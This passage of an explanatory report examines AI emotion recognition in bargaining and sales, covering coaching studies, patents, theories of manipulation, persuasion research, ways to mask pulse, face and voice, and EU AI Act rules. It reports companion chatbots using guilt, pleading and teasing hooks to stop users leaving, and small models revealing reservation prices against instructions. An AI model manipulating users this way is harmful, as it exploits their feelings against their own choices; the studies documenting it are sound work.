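Coaching also works without emotional readings. Fouarge, Fregin and colleagues (2025), in *How AI-Augmented Training Improves Worker Productivity*, studied a European financial company where software analysed transcripts of every call and trainers used the results to coach agents. The company introduced the system to some teams before others, so the researchers could compare them across nearly 188,000 calls. Coaching shortened calls by about a minute (roughly 10%) and may have slightly improved customer satisfaction. Newer agents improved most, mainly because they put customers on hold less. After coaching, more experienced agents used fewer filler words and hedges.

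Employees' reactions can reduce such gains. *Janus face of artificial intelligence feedback* reports a field experiment in which AI feedback made employees more productive, but telling them it came from AI made them less productive. The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Fast-Talking AI Chat Agent* also reports mixed results for AI assistance in text chats, from a year-long randomised experiment with 138 agents and more than 250,000 conversations.

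This makes it hard to judge a product that combines emotion detection with call summaries and coaching, as DATAMARK's does. Customers might be happier because agents have better notes. A prompt to "show empathy" could also help by reminding a tired agent to be polite, even if the software had misread the customer.

A call centre could separate these effects by giving every agent the same summaries and coaching, then randomly dividing calls into three groups: one with prompts based on the customer's voice, one with prompts at random moments and one with no prompts. If 5% of customers normally leave and the company hoped to cut that to 4.5%, it would need about 28,000 customers in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. A large call centre handles that many, so a shortage of calls doesn't explain the lack of public trials.

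### Glasses, voice assistants and personal agents in late 2026

Large technology companies are still interested in reading emotions. Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia and Meta have all applied for patents on technology that analyses voices, gestures or faces, InternetUA reported in August 2026. The Irish Times' *Workplace mood-monitoring tech may not be something to smile about* (2026) describes the four companies' interest in how people feel at work. EU law now forbids most emotion recognition at work, and about 70% of people opposed it in a Pew survey cited by InternetUA.

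One of Meta's patent applications describes a fitness coach that could listen to its owner continuously. Gil (2026) explains in *Meta's Social Media Empire Is Under Siege* that it would detect laughter, sighs and tone of voice and link them to a time, place or activity. It would also analyse pauses and breathing, according to MediaPost's *Meta Patent Tracks Emotions, Could Impact Ads* (2026). The Chinese outlet DoNews reports that the application mentions using the data to target advertising. If the platform showed an advertisement when the owner sounded stressed, the advertiser could benefit from the emotional reading without seeing it. Meta says it often patents ideas it may never use.

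Smart glasses could let a seller watch a buyer across a table. Cox (2026) reports in *Meta Patents AI Glasses to Use Facial Recognition to Identify People* that Meta has filed a patent for glasses that recognise the people in view and record clips of what they do. Gil describes a separate prototype that photographs the wearer's surroundings every few seconds. It would miss most brief expressions and is far too slow to measure a pulse. A heart beating 72 times a minute beats more than once a second. Glasses that record continuous video would capture more, but both people's heads would be moving.

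A personal AI agent could instead make a buyer harder to read. If the agent haggles with the seller by text, the seller never sees the buyer's face or hears their voice. The company that runs the agent might still hear the buyer say, in an anxious voice, that the bakery needs an oven by Friday. No public report from 2026 appears to show such a company, or a maker of smart glasses or voice assistants, selling emotional readings of its users to the businesses they bargain with.

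## Can emotional readings be used to manipulate people?

Emotional readings can help someone manipulate another person, but most tactics researchers have tested work without a camera or voice analysis. The readings could make those tactics more harmful by showing when and on whom to use them.

### What counts as manipulation?

Manipulating someone means steering their decision by exploiting a weakness in their judgement or feelings, instead of giving them a reason or a better offer. Persuasion gives reasons, as when the oven's seller points out that it uses less gas than the buyer's current one. Hard bargaining changes what is on offer. A seller who truthfully says that $48,000 is final may be unpleasant, but the buyer can still judge clearly whether the oven is worth the money.

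Philosophers disagree about what makes an influence manipulative. Noggle's *Manipulative Actions* (1996) defines manipulation as trying to give someone beliefs, desires or emotions that fall short of the manipulator's own standards. A seller who makes a buyer panic, knowing there is no hurry, fits this definition. *Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines it as hidden influence that exploits weaknesses in a person's decision-making. Klenk's *(Online) Manipulation: Sometimes Hidden, Always Careless* (2022) argues that manipulation need not be hidden. On his account, manipulators use whatever works, without caring whether it helps the other person see good reasons.

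An open guilt trip may not count as manipulation for Susser and colleagues, because it hides little, but it does for Noggle if the speaker knows there is nothing to feel guilty about. Noggle's account is a poor fit for a program that learns by trial and error to send offers to tired people, because the program has no view of how buyers ought to feel. Klenk's account covers this case well, since the program selects only for sales. On that account, a company could manipulate its customers without anyone there intending to.

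### The read-and-adjust loop

A system that adapts to a person's emotions repeats four steps:

1. It reads a state. The oven seller's software estimates from the buyer's voice that the buyer is anxious.
2. It chooses a message, a price or a moment to fit that state. It might prompt the seller to mention that the offer ends today.
3. It watches the reaction, including the buyer's face and next offer.
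4. It adjusts. If the buyer concedes, it presses again, and if the buyer goes quiet, it tries reassurance. Over thousands of calls, it can also learn which choices tend to end in a sale.

The robot in *Personalized Affective Perception via Continual Learning in Human-Agent Negotiation* ran a simple version of this loop on a laptop with a graphics chip from 2016. It had to reply within two seconds, so a second process learned in the background from new images of the participant's face. But the robot used the readings only to decide how much to demand, and the gain from adapting to each face was small.

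A reading is useful only if the best tactic depends on the person's state. In an invented example, half of all buyers are anxious. Mentioning a deadline raises anxious buyers' chance of accepting from 40% to 50%, but it annoys calm buyers and lowers theirs from 40% to 30%. Mentioning it to everyone therefore leaves the overall acceptance rate at 40%. If the software is right about 65.6% of buyers, like the *Golden Balls* algorithm, and the seller mentions the deadline only to those labelled anxious, the rate rises by about 1.6 percentage points. Perfect readings would raise it by 5.

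The obvious test is to compare a persuader that receives emotional readings with the same persuader without them, but no study appears to have done this. The negotiating robot study doesn't provide this comparison because both versions of the robot read faces. *Sympatheia* (2026) describes a voice assistant that adapts its replies to the user's speech and face, but its evaluation scored the replies for empathy, not for their effect on anyone's decisions. In one part of the evaluation, ten people acted out seven emotional states, including a neutral one, while asking ordinary questions. Evidence about manipulation therefore has to come from studies of the separate steps.

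### Pressing someone who is afraid or tired

Visible fear can make other people more generous or more selfish, depending on who stands to lose. *A Risk or an Opportunity?* (2023) reports three experiments. In the first two, participants watched a video of someone who would propose how to split a sum of money, with a warning that both sides would lose if the deal failed. They would accept lower offers from a proposer who looked frightened than from one who looked neutral. In the third, participants decided how much of a pot to take from a partner, with a warning that selfishness would harm only the partner. Those who saw a frightened face took more.

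The buyer of the oven would be in the partner's position if the seller had other customers waiting and the bakery could not open without an oven. These participants saw the fear themselves, and nobody told them to exploit it. Software could reveal fear that a seller would otherwise miss, or prompt the seller to act on it.

Software could also time its offers to a buyer's tiredness, though there seems to be no published test of this. The tactic would be hard to notice, because a seller who waits until the buyer sounds worn out doesn't have to say anything false or unusual. A mistaken reading could still do harm, since a seller who wrongly thinks a buyer is close to giving in may pressure someone who has no more money to offer.

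### Charging more for visible eagerness

Setting prices by a buyer's visible eagerness can hurt buyers far more than it helps the seller, as in the mixer example, but it is less clearly manipulation. A higher price does not distort what the buyer believes or feels, so Noggle's account would not normally cover it. The main objections are that the practice is unfair and that it uses information the buyer wanted to keep private. It is more clearly manipulation if the seller also tries to increase the eagerness, for example by inventing a rival customer when the buyer's pulse rises. It is also deceptive if the seller says everyone pays the same price.

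### Feigned anger, warmth and disappointment

People respond to the emotions the other side displays. In *The Interpersonal Effects of Anger and Happiness in Negotiations* (2004), Van Kleef, De Dreu and Manstead had participants sell phones by computer to a simulated buyer. Participants conceded more to a buyer who sent angry messages than to one who sent happy messages, because they took anger as a sign of a tougher limit. But faking anger can backfire. In *The Consequences of Faking Anger in Negotiations* (2013), Côté, Hideg and Van Kleef found that people made higher demands of opponents who faked anger, because they trusted those opponents less.

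Showing warmth may be safer for a manipulator. Keskin and colleagues cite experiments in which an artificial agent's smiles, simulated touch or warmth made people more compliant and more willing to renegotiate. People also saw the results as fairer, even when the economic outcome was the same, so a buyer who gets a poor price from a friendly agent may see no reason to complain.

An agent's emotional reactions can also help people work out its priorities, and Keskin and colleagues cite research in which this led to better agreements for both sides. An agent could abuse this by faking disappointment. If the delivery date doesn't matter to the seller, the seller's agent could look upset when the buyer asks for an earlier one, then pretend to be reluctant and agree in return for a higher price.

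*Deal Me Maybe* (Luca, Singh and Lepri, 2026) tested emotional displays between AI agents. A buyer and a seller, both running on the same language model, negotiated the sale of 350 real products. Each agent's prompt assigned it one of six emotional states. The table shows averages across five older models, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

| Buyer's assigned emotion | Negotiations ending in a deal | Average discount when there was a deal |
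|---|---|---|
| Anger | 0.4% | 0% |
| Fear | 3.5% | 17.4% |
| Sadness | 6.4% | 10.0% |
| Surprise | 13.1% | 8.0% |
| Neutral | 15.3% | 8.6% |
| Happiness | 28.9% | 10.1% |

The deal rates are low partly because half of the buyers had a budget below the seller's cost, so those agents could not agree without breaking their instructions. Fearful buyers got the largest discounts, but they closed so few deals that happy buyers saved more overall. If a failed deal counts as no saving, happy buyers saved about 2.9% of the retail price per negotiation, and fearful buyers about 0.6%.

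These results mostly show how a model behaves when its prompt tells it to be angry or happy, but a manipulator would care more about the effect on the other side. Happy sellers closed deals 10.3% of the time, less often than neutral sellers (12.3%) or surprised sellers (18.0%) but more often than angry sellers (5.9%). Happy sellers did give smaller discounts than neutral ones (9.6% compared with 16.0%), but their prompt also told them to aim for strong margins, which could explain the difference. No people took part, so the study is weak evidence of how a human buyer would respond.

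### Companion apps that won't say goodbye

The clearest evidence of emotional manipulation by commercial AI comes from companion apps, which offer chatbots as friends, partners or confidants. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested six of these apps, 200 times each. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four messages with the chatbot and then said goodbye. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of replies to the goodbye used tactics such as guilt, pressure or a teasing hint to keep the user there, with rates from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth app, a wellness service called Flourish, never used such tactics, so an app can offer companionship without them.

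The researchers then had 1,161 US adults chat with a companion chatbot for 15 minutes and say goodbye. After an ordinary farewell, people stayed for another 16 seconds on average. When the chatbot said it wanted to tell them one more thing before they left, they stayed for 98 seconds, and the average number of messages they sent rose from 0.23 to 3.6. When it pleaded that it existed solely for them and needed them, they stayed for 42 seconds.

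Curiosity explained much of the effect of the teasing hint, but enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. The other tactics drew both angry and polite replies. In about three quarters of the 250 continued conversations that the researchers read, the person said again that they wanted to leave. In a final experiment, the tactics made people more likely to see the app as manipulative, plan to quit and criticise it to others. Needy and coercive messages caused the worst reactions.

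These apps responded to a typed goodbye, not to a face or voice. Emotional readings might let an app step in earlier, when a user sighs or sounds bored, but a sigh is a much less certain sign that someone is leaving than the word "goodbye". The pleas also show why it matters whether manipulation is defined as hidden, since many users could see what the chatbot was doing and resented it, yet it still delayed them.

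### Bluffing that the machine can see a lie

A lie detector doesn't have to work to help a seller manipulate a buyer. Arrestees in the Oklahoma jail study seem to have become more honest just because they believed the software worked. A seller could show the buyer a screen reading "deception risk: high" and ask whether $45,000 is really their limit. A bluffing buyer might reveal a higher limit, and an honest buyer might offer more than they can afford to show good faith.

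No published experiment appears to have tested this bluff in a negotiation. Negotiators may be harder to frighten than arrestees, and a buyer can end the call.

Telling people about a system does not necessarily protect them from manipulation. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that disclosing that a chatbot was meant to persuade made it less persuasive, even though about 96% of its claims scored as accurate. But a notice that "this call uses deception analysis" could make a bluff that the software can detect lies more convincing. A notice that also gave the software's error rate on unfamiliar people would be more useful.

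### Does persuasive AI need to read emotions?

AI can already out-persuade experts without reading anyone's face, voice or pulse. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with people in nearly 19,000 text conversations. On political issues, AI moved people's views 4.6 percentage points further than elite debaters did, including four world champions. In another experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional canvassers.

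The AI could have picked up some emotion from people's words, but its advantage seems to have come mainly from the amount of information it gave. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human message length and writing speed, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had trained against it. People were also poor at noticing false claims, since the share of false claims in a conversation had almost no connection with whether they felt their partner had lied. Giving someone 37 accurate facts is ordinary persuasion, but a system that makes claims without regard to whether they are true would be manipulative on Klenk's account.

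The same approach worked on many kinds of people, so emotional readings have less to add. The AI's advantage was statistically clear in 45 of the 49 demographic, political and psychological groups examined. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) found that OpenAI's o3 model persuaded real people by giving them large amounts of information, without working out what they knew or wanted. That approach failed against a rational computer program that needed specific facts. It might also fail to persuade a careful buyer who wants to know only the oven's age, power use and repair history.

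The evidence on tailored messages is mixed. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) cites one study in which AI messages written to fit people's psychological profiles were more persuasive, and another in which personalisation had only small effects. Neither study shows whether live emotional readings would make messages more persuasive, because a personality profile changes slowly and a tell may last only a few seconds.

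Covert persuasion can also be weak. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 people a chatbot for everyday use. With some of them, the chatbot argued against their view of universal basic income whenever it could raise the topic naturally. After eight weeks, this had shifted support by about 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points after a single openly persuasive conversation. The chatbot chose its moments by topic, so the study did not test arguments timed to the user's mood.

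Four in ten people assigned to the covert chatbot never encountered its arguments because the topic did not come up. A seller would not have this problem, since the buyer has called to talk about the price. Even after accounting for people who never encountered the arguments, Velez and colleagues estimated that the covert chatbot's effect was only about a fifth as large as the open conversation's. People with the covert chatbot also found it slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

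Neither experiment used emotional readings, so neither can show that they are harmless. The results do suggest that a company that wants to influence people would get more from a system that argues well than from one that reads faces.

### Would accurate readings be worse?

Much of the criticism of emotion recognition concerns its errors, but some critics think an accurate system would do more damage. Prégent (2026), in *Technosocial risks of 'ideal' emotion recognition technologies*, imagines software that reliably infers people's feelings in real time. Prégent argues that people use expressions for more than reporting their feelings. Someone can sincerely apologise while still irritated, because the apology commits them to behaving better even if their feelings haven't changed yet. If a screen labelled them "irritated", the other person might reject the apology. Doctors could no longer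 calm patients by hiding their own worry, and a polite smile could no longer keep a minor annoyance from becoming an argument.

The oven's buyer may also need to stay polite. A buyer who is insulted by the first price but smiles and keeps talking gives the seller a chance to make a better offer. If the seller's screen displays "angry", the conversation may turn into an argument about the buyer's attitude.

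Institutions could also draw the wrong conclusion from a correct reading. *Искусственный интеллект и распознавание эмоций* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, describes a scenario from Prégent's doctoral research in which software detects that a surgeon is upset before an operation. The cause is a painful divorce, but the hospital treats the surgeon as a risk, and the surgeon has to reveal the divorce to explain the reading. Tech Policy Press' *How AI-Powered Emotional Surveillance Can Threaten Personal Autonomy and Democracy* argues that better accuracy would not necessarily make the technology less frightening, because it would expose people's minds to those with power over them.

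One objection is that people would adapt, as they have to other losses of privacy. Prégent replies that the new customs would not serve the same purpose. If forgiveness counted only once a machine had confirmed the feeling, nobody could commit to forgiving someone while still working through resentment.

This reply may go too far. Spouses and old friends often know when an apology is grudging and accept it anyway. They can ask what is wrong and weigh the answer against years of good behaviour. The danger seems to depend less on accuracy than on whether people treat a reading as conclusive. Prégent's own proposals partly reflect this, since they would keep emotional data out of performance reviews, disciplinary decisions and judgements of sincerity.

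Hiding eagerness is also harder to defend as a social good than a tactful apology. It mainly protects the buyer's share of the gain, and in Myerson's example bluffing can prevent a sale that both sides want. But a system that reads only the buyer removes the buyer's protection and leaves the seller's in place.

Defenders of emotion recognition can point to uses that help people, including the person being read. Prégent accepts that it could expose someone who pretends to care in order to exploit others, and that close scrutiny may be justified in narrow, high-stakes settings. The Ukrainian news report on Prégent's research mentions earlier diagnosis of neurological disorders and help for people who struggle to recognise emotions. In a dispute, software that detected rising anger could suggest a break or a kinder reply. Keskin and colleagues cite research in which anger kept negotiators deadlocked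 and expressions of compassion helped them move towards agreement. A bank could also slow down a sale when a customer sounds confused or distressed.

Mistakes matter less when the software is used to help the customer. If a bank's software wrongly labels a customer as confused, the customer hears an explanation twice. If a seller's software wrongly labels a buyer as eager, the buyer may lose the deal or pay too much. But the same reading can serve either purpose. A lender that learns a caller is frightened could offer more time or push for a signature. To help customers trust its intentions, a company could let readings trigger only explanations, pauses and transfers to a person, never a price or a deadline. An auditor could check the software's records for breaches of that rule without working out what any customer had felt.

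## Can people hide their tells, and what does hiding cost?

A buyer who doesn't trust a seller's promises about emotional readings can try to keep the software from reading anything useful. Every method leaves some signals exposed, and most also hide signals the buyer would want the seller to see.

### Keeping a straight face

Kavanagh, Whitehouse and Waller (2024), in *Being facially expressive is socially advantageous*, recorded 52 people on video calls with a researcher who posed as another participant. At the end of the call, each person had to keep a still face while the researcher leaned into the camera, smiled for 15 seconds and then admitted the deception. People whose faces had moved more during the call were worse at keeping still. Expressiveness also changed little between the friendly and competitive parts of the call, so a naturally expressive buyer may not become harder to read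 when negotiating price.

A poker face can also make a bad impression. Both the researcher and people who watched clips liked expressive participants more, and a second dataset of 1,315 people showed the same pattern. The participants also bargained over a bonus after the researcher proposed to keep 80% of it. Just under half of them got an equal split, and nobody got more than half. In an exploratory analysis of about 50 people, the more expressive people did better in the bargaining if they were also agreeable, while expressiveness made no difference for the rest. *Facially Expressive People are More Popular in Newly Formed Groups* similarly found that groups saw expressive members as warmer and more cooperative.

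An expressive face may reveal less than people assume. Observers in Kavanagh and colleagues' study thought expressive people were easier to read, but guessed their thoughts and intentions no more accurately. The researchers also cite evidence that suppressing one's own expressions makes it harder to read other people's.

### Writing, or sending an agent

Turning off the camera hides the buyer's face and pulse but not their voice. In the *Golden Balls* experiment, viewers did slightly better than chance only with sound, so the buyer may be hiding the less informative cues. Bargaining in writing also hides the voice and gives the buyer time to think. The seller still has the buyer's words, offers and reply times, and offers are often better evidence than a face.

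An AI agent keeps the buyer out of the conversation, but it can have tells of its own. Several small models in *LLM Rationalis?* disclosed their reservation price early, against instructions. A buyer can limit that risk by setting the agent's limit below the real one and requiring it to ask before going higher. Using an agent may also get the buyer worse terms, as happened to players labelled as AI in the group bargaining experiment by Godazgar and colleagues.

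### Hiding the pulse

Blurring the skin in a video does almost nothing to hide a person's pulse, because pulse software averages the colour over large areas of the face. Bhutani, Elgendi and Menon (2025), in *Preserving privacy and video quality through remote physiological signal removal*, name negotiation as one setting where someone could misuse a pulse reading. They tested 11 simple filters on videos of six people. With one standard estimation method, the average error in the pulse reading was 5.1 beats a minute on the original videos and 5.5 after a median blur. Replacing each frame with an average of the last 20 raised the error to 19.7, but smeared movement and ran at only 11 frames a second on a laptop.

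Adding a false pulse works better. In *Balancing cardiac privacy with quality in video recordings*, Elgendi, Yu and colleagues (2025) made the green in parts of the face rise and fall at a randomly chosen heart rate, by up to two levels on the usual 0 to 255 scale. The table shows the average error, in beats a minute, for the same estimation method.

| Activity | Original video | False pulse added |
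|---|---|---|
| Sitting still | 2.0 | 49.3 |
| Turning the head | 4.0 | 50.2 |
| Talking outdoors | 8.5 | 47.5 |
| Exercising | 10.1 | 26.2 |

These tests again used only six people, and they included no neural networks. The filter adds a false pulse without removing the real one, so software designed to look for two rhythms might find both. The researchers saved their videos without losing any detail, whereas video calls compress the picture. Compression might erase the false pulse but could well erase the real one too.

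Zhou, Paruchuri and colleagues (2025), in *Editing Physiological Signals in Videos Using Latent Representations*, instead trained a network to rebuild the face with a chosen heart rate. When they set it to 120 beats per minute, all seven estimators they tried, including four neural networks, gave readings within about 10 to 15 beats of the target on average. A buyer could use such a tool to look calm throughout a call, but it processes video in blocks of 128 frames, or about four seconds, which would delay the conversation awkwardly. Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *rePPG*, describe another way to insert a chosen pulse.

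People can even fake a pulse without editing the video. In *Digital and Physical-World Attacks on Remote Pulse Detection*, Speth, Vance and colleagues (2021) did this with hard-to-see flicker from LED lights close to the face. The same technique made a 3D-printed mask appear to have a strong pulse.

### Disguising the voice

Most voice anonymisers try to hide who is speaking while preserving how the speaker feels, which is the wrong aim for a negotiator who wants to hide emotion. *The Third VoicePrivacy Challenge* (Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues, 2026) reports on a competition with that aim. Some leading systems remove emotion anyway.

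Gaznepoglu and Peters (2025), in *Why disentanglement-based speaker anonymization systems fail at preserving emotions?*, studied a system that disguises a voice by breaking speech into components, changing the one that identifies the speaker and rebuilding the sound. They found that the components it keeps contain little information about emotion, and that the rebuilding leaves traces that make emotion software more likely to label the speaker angry. If a buyer used this system to hide anxiety, the seller's software could label the buyer angry instead.

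A tool designed to hide emotion can also distort the words. The method in *Emotionless* (2019) cut emotion recognition accuracy by 96%, but speech recognition software then had a word error rate of 35%, which is a serious problem when the words include a price. A more thorough approach is to convert speech to text and have a synthetic voice read it. This discards the speaker's own intonation and rhythm by design, as Webber, Watts and colleagues note in *Voice Conversion-based Privacy through Adversarial Information Hiding* (2024), so it would also remove sincere enthusiasm.

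An anonymised recording can still reveal facts about the speaker. In *Voice Privacy from an Attribute-based Perspective* (2026), software given a single anonymised recording identified the speaker's profession 57% of the time with one anonymiser and 26% with another. A seller could use a caller's profession to guess what they can afford, without reading any emotion.

### Borrowed faces

Live face-swapping software doesn't hide the pulse. *High-quality deepfakes have a heart!* (2025) reports that pulse software could read the real person's heart rate through a swapped face, with an average error of 3.24 beats a minute, compared with 1.80 for genuine video. The researchers filmed in a studio with good lighting, so the readings would probably be less accurate on a call. But a face swap also copies the person's expressions, which a negotiator most wants to hide.

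*PulseGuard* (2026) explains that a face animated from a still picture has no real pulse because it isn't based on video of the person. Some software detects a pulse-like signal in such faces, but *Pulse or Provenance?* (2026) found that the signal was just as useful for spotting fakes when taken from the background, so it isn't a heartbeat.

### What an avatar can keep

Avatars can also transmit some expressions and hide others. *Real-time Facial Communication Restores Cooperation After Defection in Social Dilemmas* (Oudah and Wooders, 2026) tested the effect of such avatars on 172 students who played a repeated prisoner's dilemma in fixed pairs. Each player earned 60 points if both cooperated and 20 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 80 and the other player nothing. The game lasted at least 30 rounds, after which each round had a 10% chance of being the last.

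A webcam and emotion recognition software tracked every student's face. Half of the students saw a cartoon face that showed their partner's strongest emotion whenever the software scored that emotion above 60 out of 100, and looked neutral otherwise. The other half saw no face. The odds of cooperating were about 1.6 times as high for students who saw the cartoon face. For a typical student, that means cooperating in about 76% of rounds, compared with about 67% without the face.

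The difference came after either player had defected, when those who could see an avatar were more likely to cooperate in the next round. After either had cooperated, the two groups cooperated at similar rates. Players who could see an avatar also rated their partners as more forgiving. Oudah and Wooders suggest that a sad face after a defection can show regret and make the other player more willing to try again. Even so, the previous round's choices predicted the next choice much better than smiles did.

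The size of the effect is less certain than the paper's statistics suggest. The sessions with avatars took place about five months before those without. The main analysis also lists 86 players rather than 172, which suggests it counted two people with the same ID number as one. If so, the true margin of error is much larger, and chance could explain the overall difference.

If the effect is real, it shows what people lose by turning off their cameras. The software recorded both groups, but the students also showed more emotion when their partner could see it, so some of their expressions may have been messages to the partner rather than tells. A buyer who turns down $48,000 with a rueful smile may keep the seller talking, while the same refusal by email could end the negotiation.

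The cartoon avatar's threshold may be a useful compromise, since it lets through a broad smile and hides a brief tightening of the lips. But whoever runs the software still has the full readings, and Oudah and Wooders analysed expressions too faint to change the avatar. The avatar would therefore do little to protect a buyer if the seller provided the video platform.

### When buyers learn to mask

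People who know software is watching them have a reason to mislead it, and a fairly small number of them can make it useless. In the mixer example, half the buyers value the mixer at $100 and half at $60, and the software labels 65.6% of each group correctly. The seller earns more by asking $100 instead of $60 only if more than 60% of the buyers labeled "high" value the mixer at $100.

Suppose 30% of the $100 buyers learn to look indifferent, so that the software always labels them "low". Among 1,000 buyers, the software then labels as "high" about 230 who value the mixer at $100 and 172 who value it at $60. Only 57% of these "high" labels are right, so the seller should go back to charging everyone $60. A seller who keeps trusting the labels earns $58.86 per buyer rather than $60. Once about 21% of the $100 buyers hide their interest, the labels are worth nothing to the seller, and the $100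 buyers who don't hide it get the lower price too.

The seller can retrain the software on buyers who mask their emotions, but this requires new recordings of buyers whose price limits are known. If the seller stops using the software, buyers have no reason to keep masking, and its labels may become useful again. No published test appears to have measured how much accuracy an emotion-reading system loses once bargainers know about it. The National Research Council's favourable findings on the polygraph applied only to people who had not learned to beat it.

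### Reading a refusal

Refusing to be read can reveal something. Suppose five buyers would pay up to $60, $70, $80, $90 and $100 for a mixer, and the seller has software that reads these limits perfectly. The seller offers anyone who turns on their camera a price $5 below their limit.

If all the cameras are off, the seller's best single price is $60, because all five buyers will pay it. The $60 buyer gains nothing at that price, so they turn on the camera to save $5. The seller now knows that everyone still hiding would pay at least $70, and raises the price to $70. The $70 buyer then has the same reason to turn on the camera, and this continues up to the $100 buyer. Economists call this unravelling. Each buyer makes a sensible choice, but the $100 buyer ends up saving $5 instead of $40, and only the $60 buyer is better off than when all the cameras were off.

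Real refusals are harder to interpret, because people also turn off cameras for privacy or because of a bad connection. Suppose there are again only $60 and $100 buyers, in equal numbers, and 20% of the $60 buyers and 40% of the $100 buyers keep their cameras off. Two-thirds of the people with cameras off then value the mixer at $100, so the seller does best to ask them for $100, and a $60 buyer with a broken webcam loses the deal. If only 25% of the $100 buyers kept their cameras off, they would make up 56% of the people with cameras off, and the seller should ignore the refusal.

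A calling service could prevent this inference by removing the pulse signal from everyone's video by default, because a missing signal would then reveal nothing about the person.

### Who can afford to hide?

Professional negotiators can practise, choose how to communicate and take a break when a price surprises them. A company can also send an employee who doesn't know its lowest acceptable price and so can't reveal it. Consumers buying for themselves can't do that, and they may be unaware that AI is reading their tells, as Budapest Bank's customers were.

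Job applicants who refuse a recorded video interview may lose their chance at the job. The unravelling problem is worse for suspects, because innocent people have the most reason to volunteer for a test, and an inaccurate test can then count against them, as a polygraph did against Emmanuel Mervilus.

People whose faces software often misreads, such as some autistic people and people with facial paralysis, may have the strongest reason to avoid being read by it. Bargaining in writing protects them from a false reading, but a seller or employer may wonder why they asked to bargain that way. Software may also work poorly for people with glasses or thick beards. Oudah and Wooders excluded students with either to avoid distorting the measurements.

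### If both sides have the software

Giving the buyer the same software would not necessarily make the bargain fairer. In the mixer example, the seller names one price and the buyer can only accept it or leave, so a buyer who learned that the seller would otherwise scrap the mixer could not use that fact to haggle. The seller can also test and adjust the software over thousands of sales, while the bakery may buy only one oven in ten years. And if the seller uses an AI agent or a fixed price list, there is no face for the buyer's software to read.

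Accurate readings on both sides could still save some deals. In Myerson's example, an owner who can read the buyer's eagerness gains by feigning reluctance. That trick would not work on a buyer who could see the owner's eagerness. The owner and buyer would still have to agree on how to divide the gain, and a misreading by either side could bring back the suspicion.

Oudah and Wooders' avatars were a more open shared tool, because each player saw the other's displayed expression and could respond to it. If each side had a private screen of readings instead, neither would know what the other had seen or be able to correct a mistake.

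## What does European Union law forbid, and what does it allow?

In the European Union, an employer may not use AI to infer workers' emotions from their faces or voices, but a company may usually do this to its customers if it tells them. Both rules come from the *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), known as the AI Act. *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explain how the European Commission, the EU's executive body, interprets the Act's bans. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation of the Act.

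### What counts as emotion recognition?

The Act defines an emotion recognition system as an AI system whose purpose is to identify or infer people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data. Biometric data are personal data that software extracts from someone's body or behaviour, such as their face, voice, heartbeat, walk or typing rhythm. They count as biometric even if the software doesn't use them to identify anyone. The label "stressed, likely to accept" on the oven seller's screen gives both an emotion and an intention, and either would fit the definition.

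The definition does not cover software that infers a buyer's mood only from the words of an email, because words are not biometric data, but it does cover software that also uses the buyer's typing rhythm. By the same logic, a program that reads a call transcript should fall outside the definition unless it also measures pitch. This distinction has little to do with how much a system reveals, because words are often a better guide to mood than a face or voice.

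Noting that someone is smiling is not emotion recognition either. The Commission gives the example of a broadcaster that uses software to count how often its presenters smile at the camera. If the software inferred that a presenter was happy, that would be emotion recognition.

This exemption covers only readily apparent expressions, such as a frown or a raised voice, and it stops applying when someone uses them to infer an emotion. A pulse estimated from video is not readily apparent. A display that showed only "pulse up about 12, brows raised" would therefore be a borderline case. Its maker could argue that the software infers nothing, but few sellers would want it for any purpose other than guessing what buyers feel.

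Pain and fatigue count as physical states, so a system that warns a sleepy driver is outside the definition. But a company can't avoid the rules by calling anger an "attitude". The Commission also treats emotional arousal and anxiousness as emotions.

### The ban at work and in education

The Act bans companies from selling or using AI to infer emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. Its preamble cites serious doubts about the science, including limited reliability, specificity and generalisability. Those three qualities are among the four conditions that Barrett and colleagues set for inferring an emotion from a face. The preamble also cites the imbalance of power between employers and workers, and between schools and students.

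The Commission interprets "workplace" broadly to include shops, cars and video meetings. The ban protects contractors, trainees, volunteers and job applicants as well as employees. In education, it covers admissions tests as well as teaching. Someone learning a language at home may choose an app that reads their emotions, but a school may not require its students to use one. A school may track students' eyes during an online exam to catch cheating, as long as the software does not also infer anxiety.

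The exceptions for medical and safety uses are narrow. Therapeutic uses require a certified medical device, and the Commission also accepts emotion recognition that helps autistic employees or makes work more accessible to blind or deaf people. It does not accept systems that monitor staff for burnout or depression. The safety exception covers only the protection of life and health, so an employer cannot use it to prevent theft or fraud. An employer could monitor the stress of someone who handles dangerous chemicals if a lapse in concentration would put people at risk, but could not use the readings to judge that person's performance.

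The definition covers systems that infer emotions or intentions from biometric data, but the ban mentions neither intentions nor biometric data. The Commission reads both into the ban, for consistency with the rest of the Act. This widens the ban to cover intentions and narrows it to systems that use biometric data, but a court could disagree with either change. If a court took the wording literally, an employer that used AI to infer anger from staff emails would break the law, while one that used AI to predict from workers' faces who would resign might not.

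### Manipulation that causes significant harm

Two other bans apply in any setting, including ordinary sales. One covers AI that uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The other covers AI that exploits someone's age, disability or specific social or economic situation. Both apply only if the system is meant to distort people's behaviour, or does distort it, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The Commission says lawful persuasion falls outside both bans, as does manipulation that is unlikely to cause significant harm.

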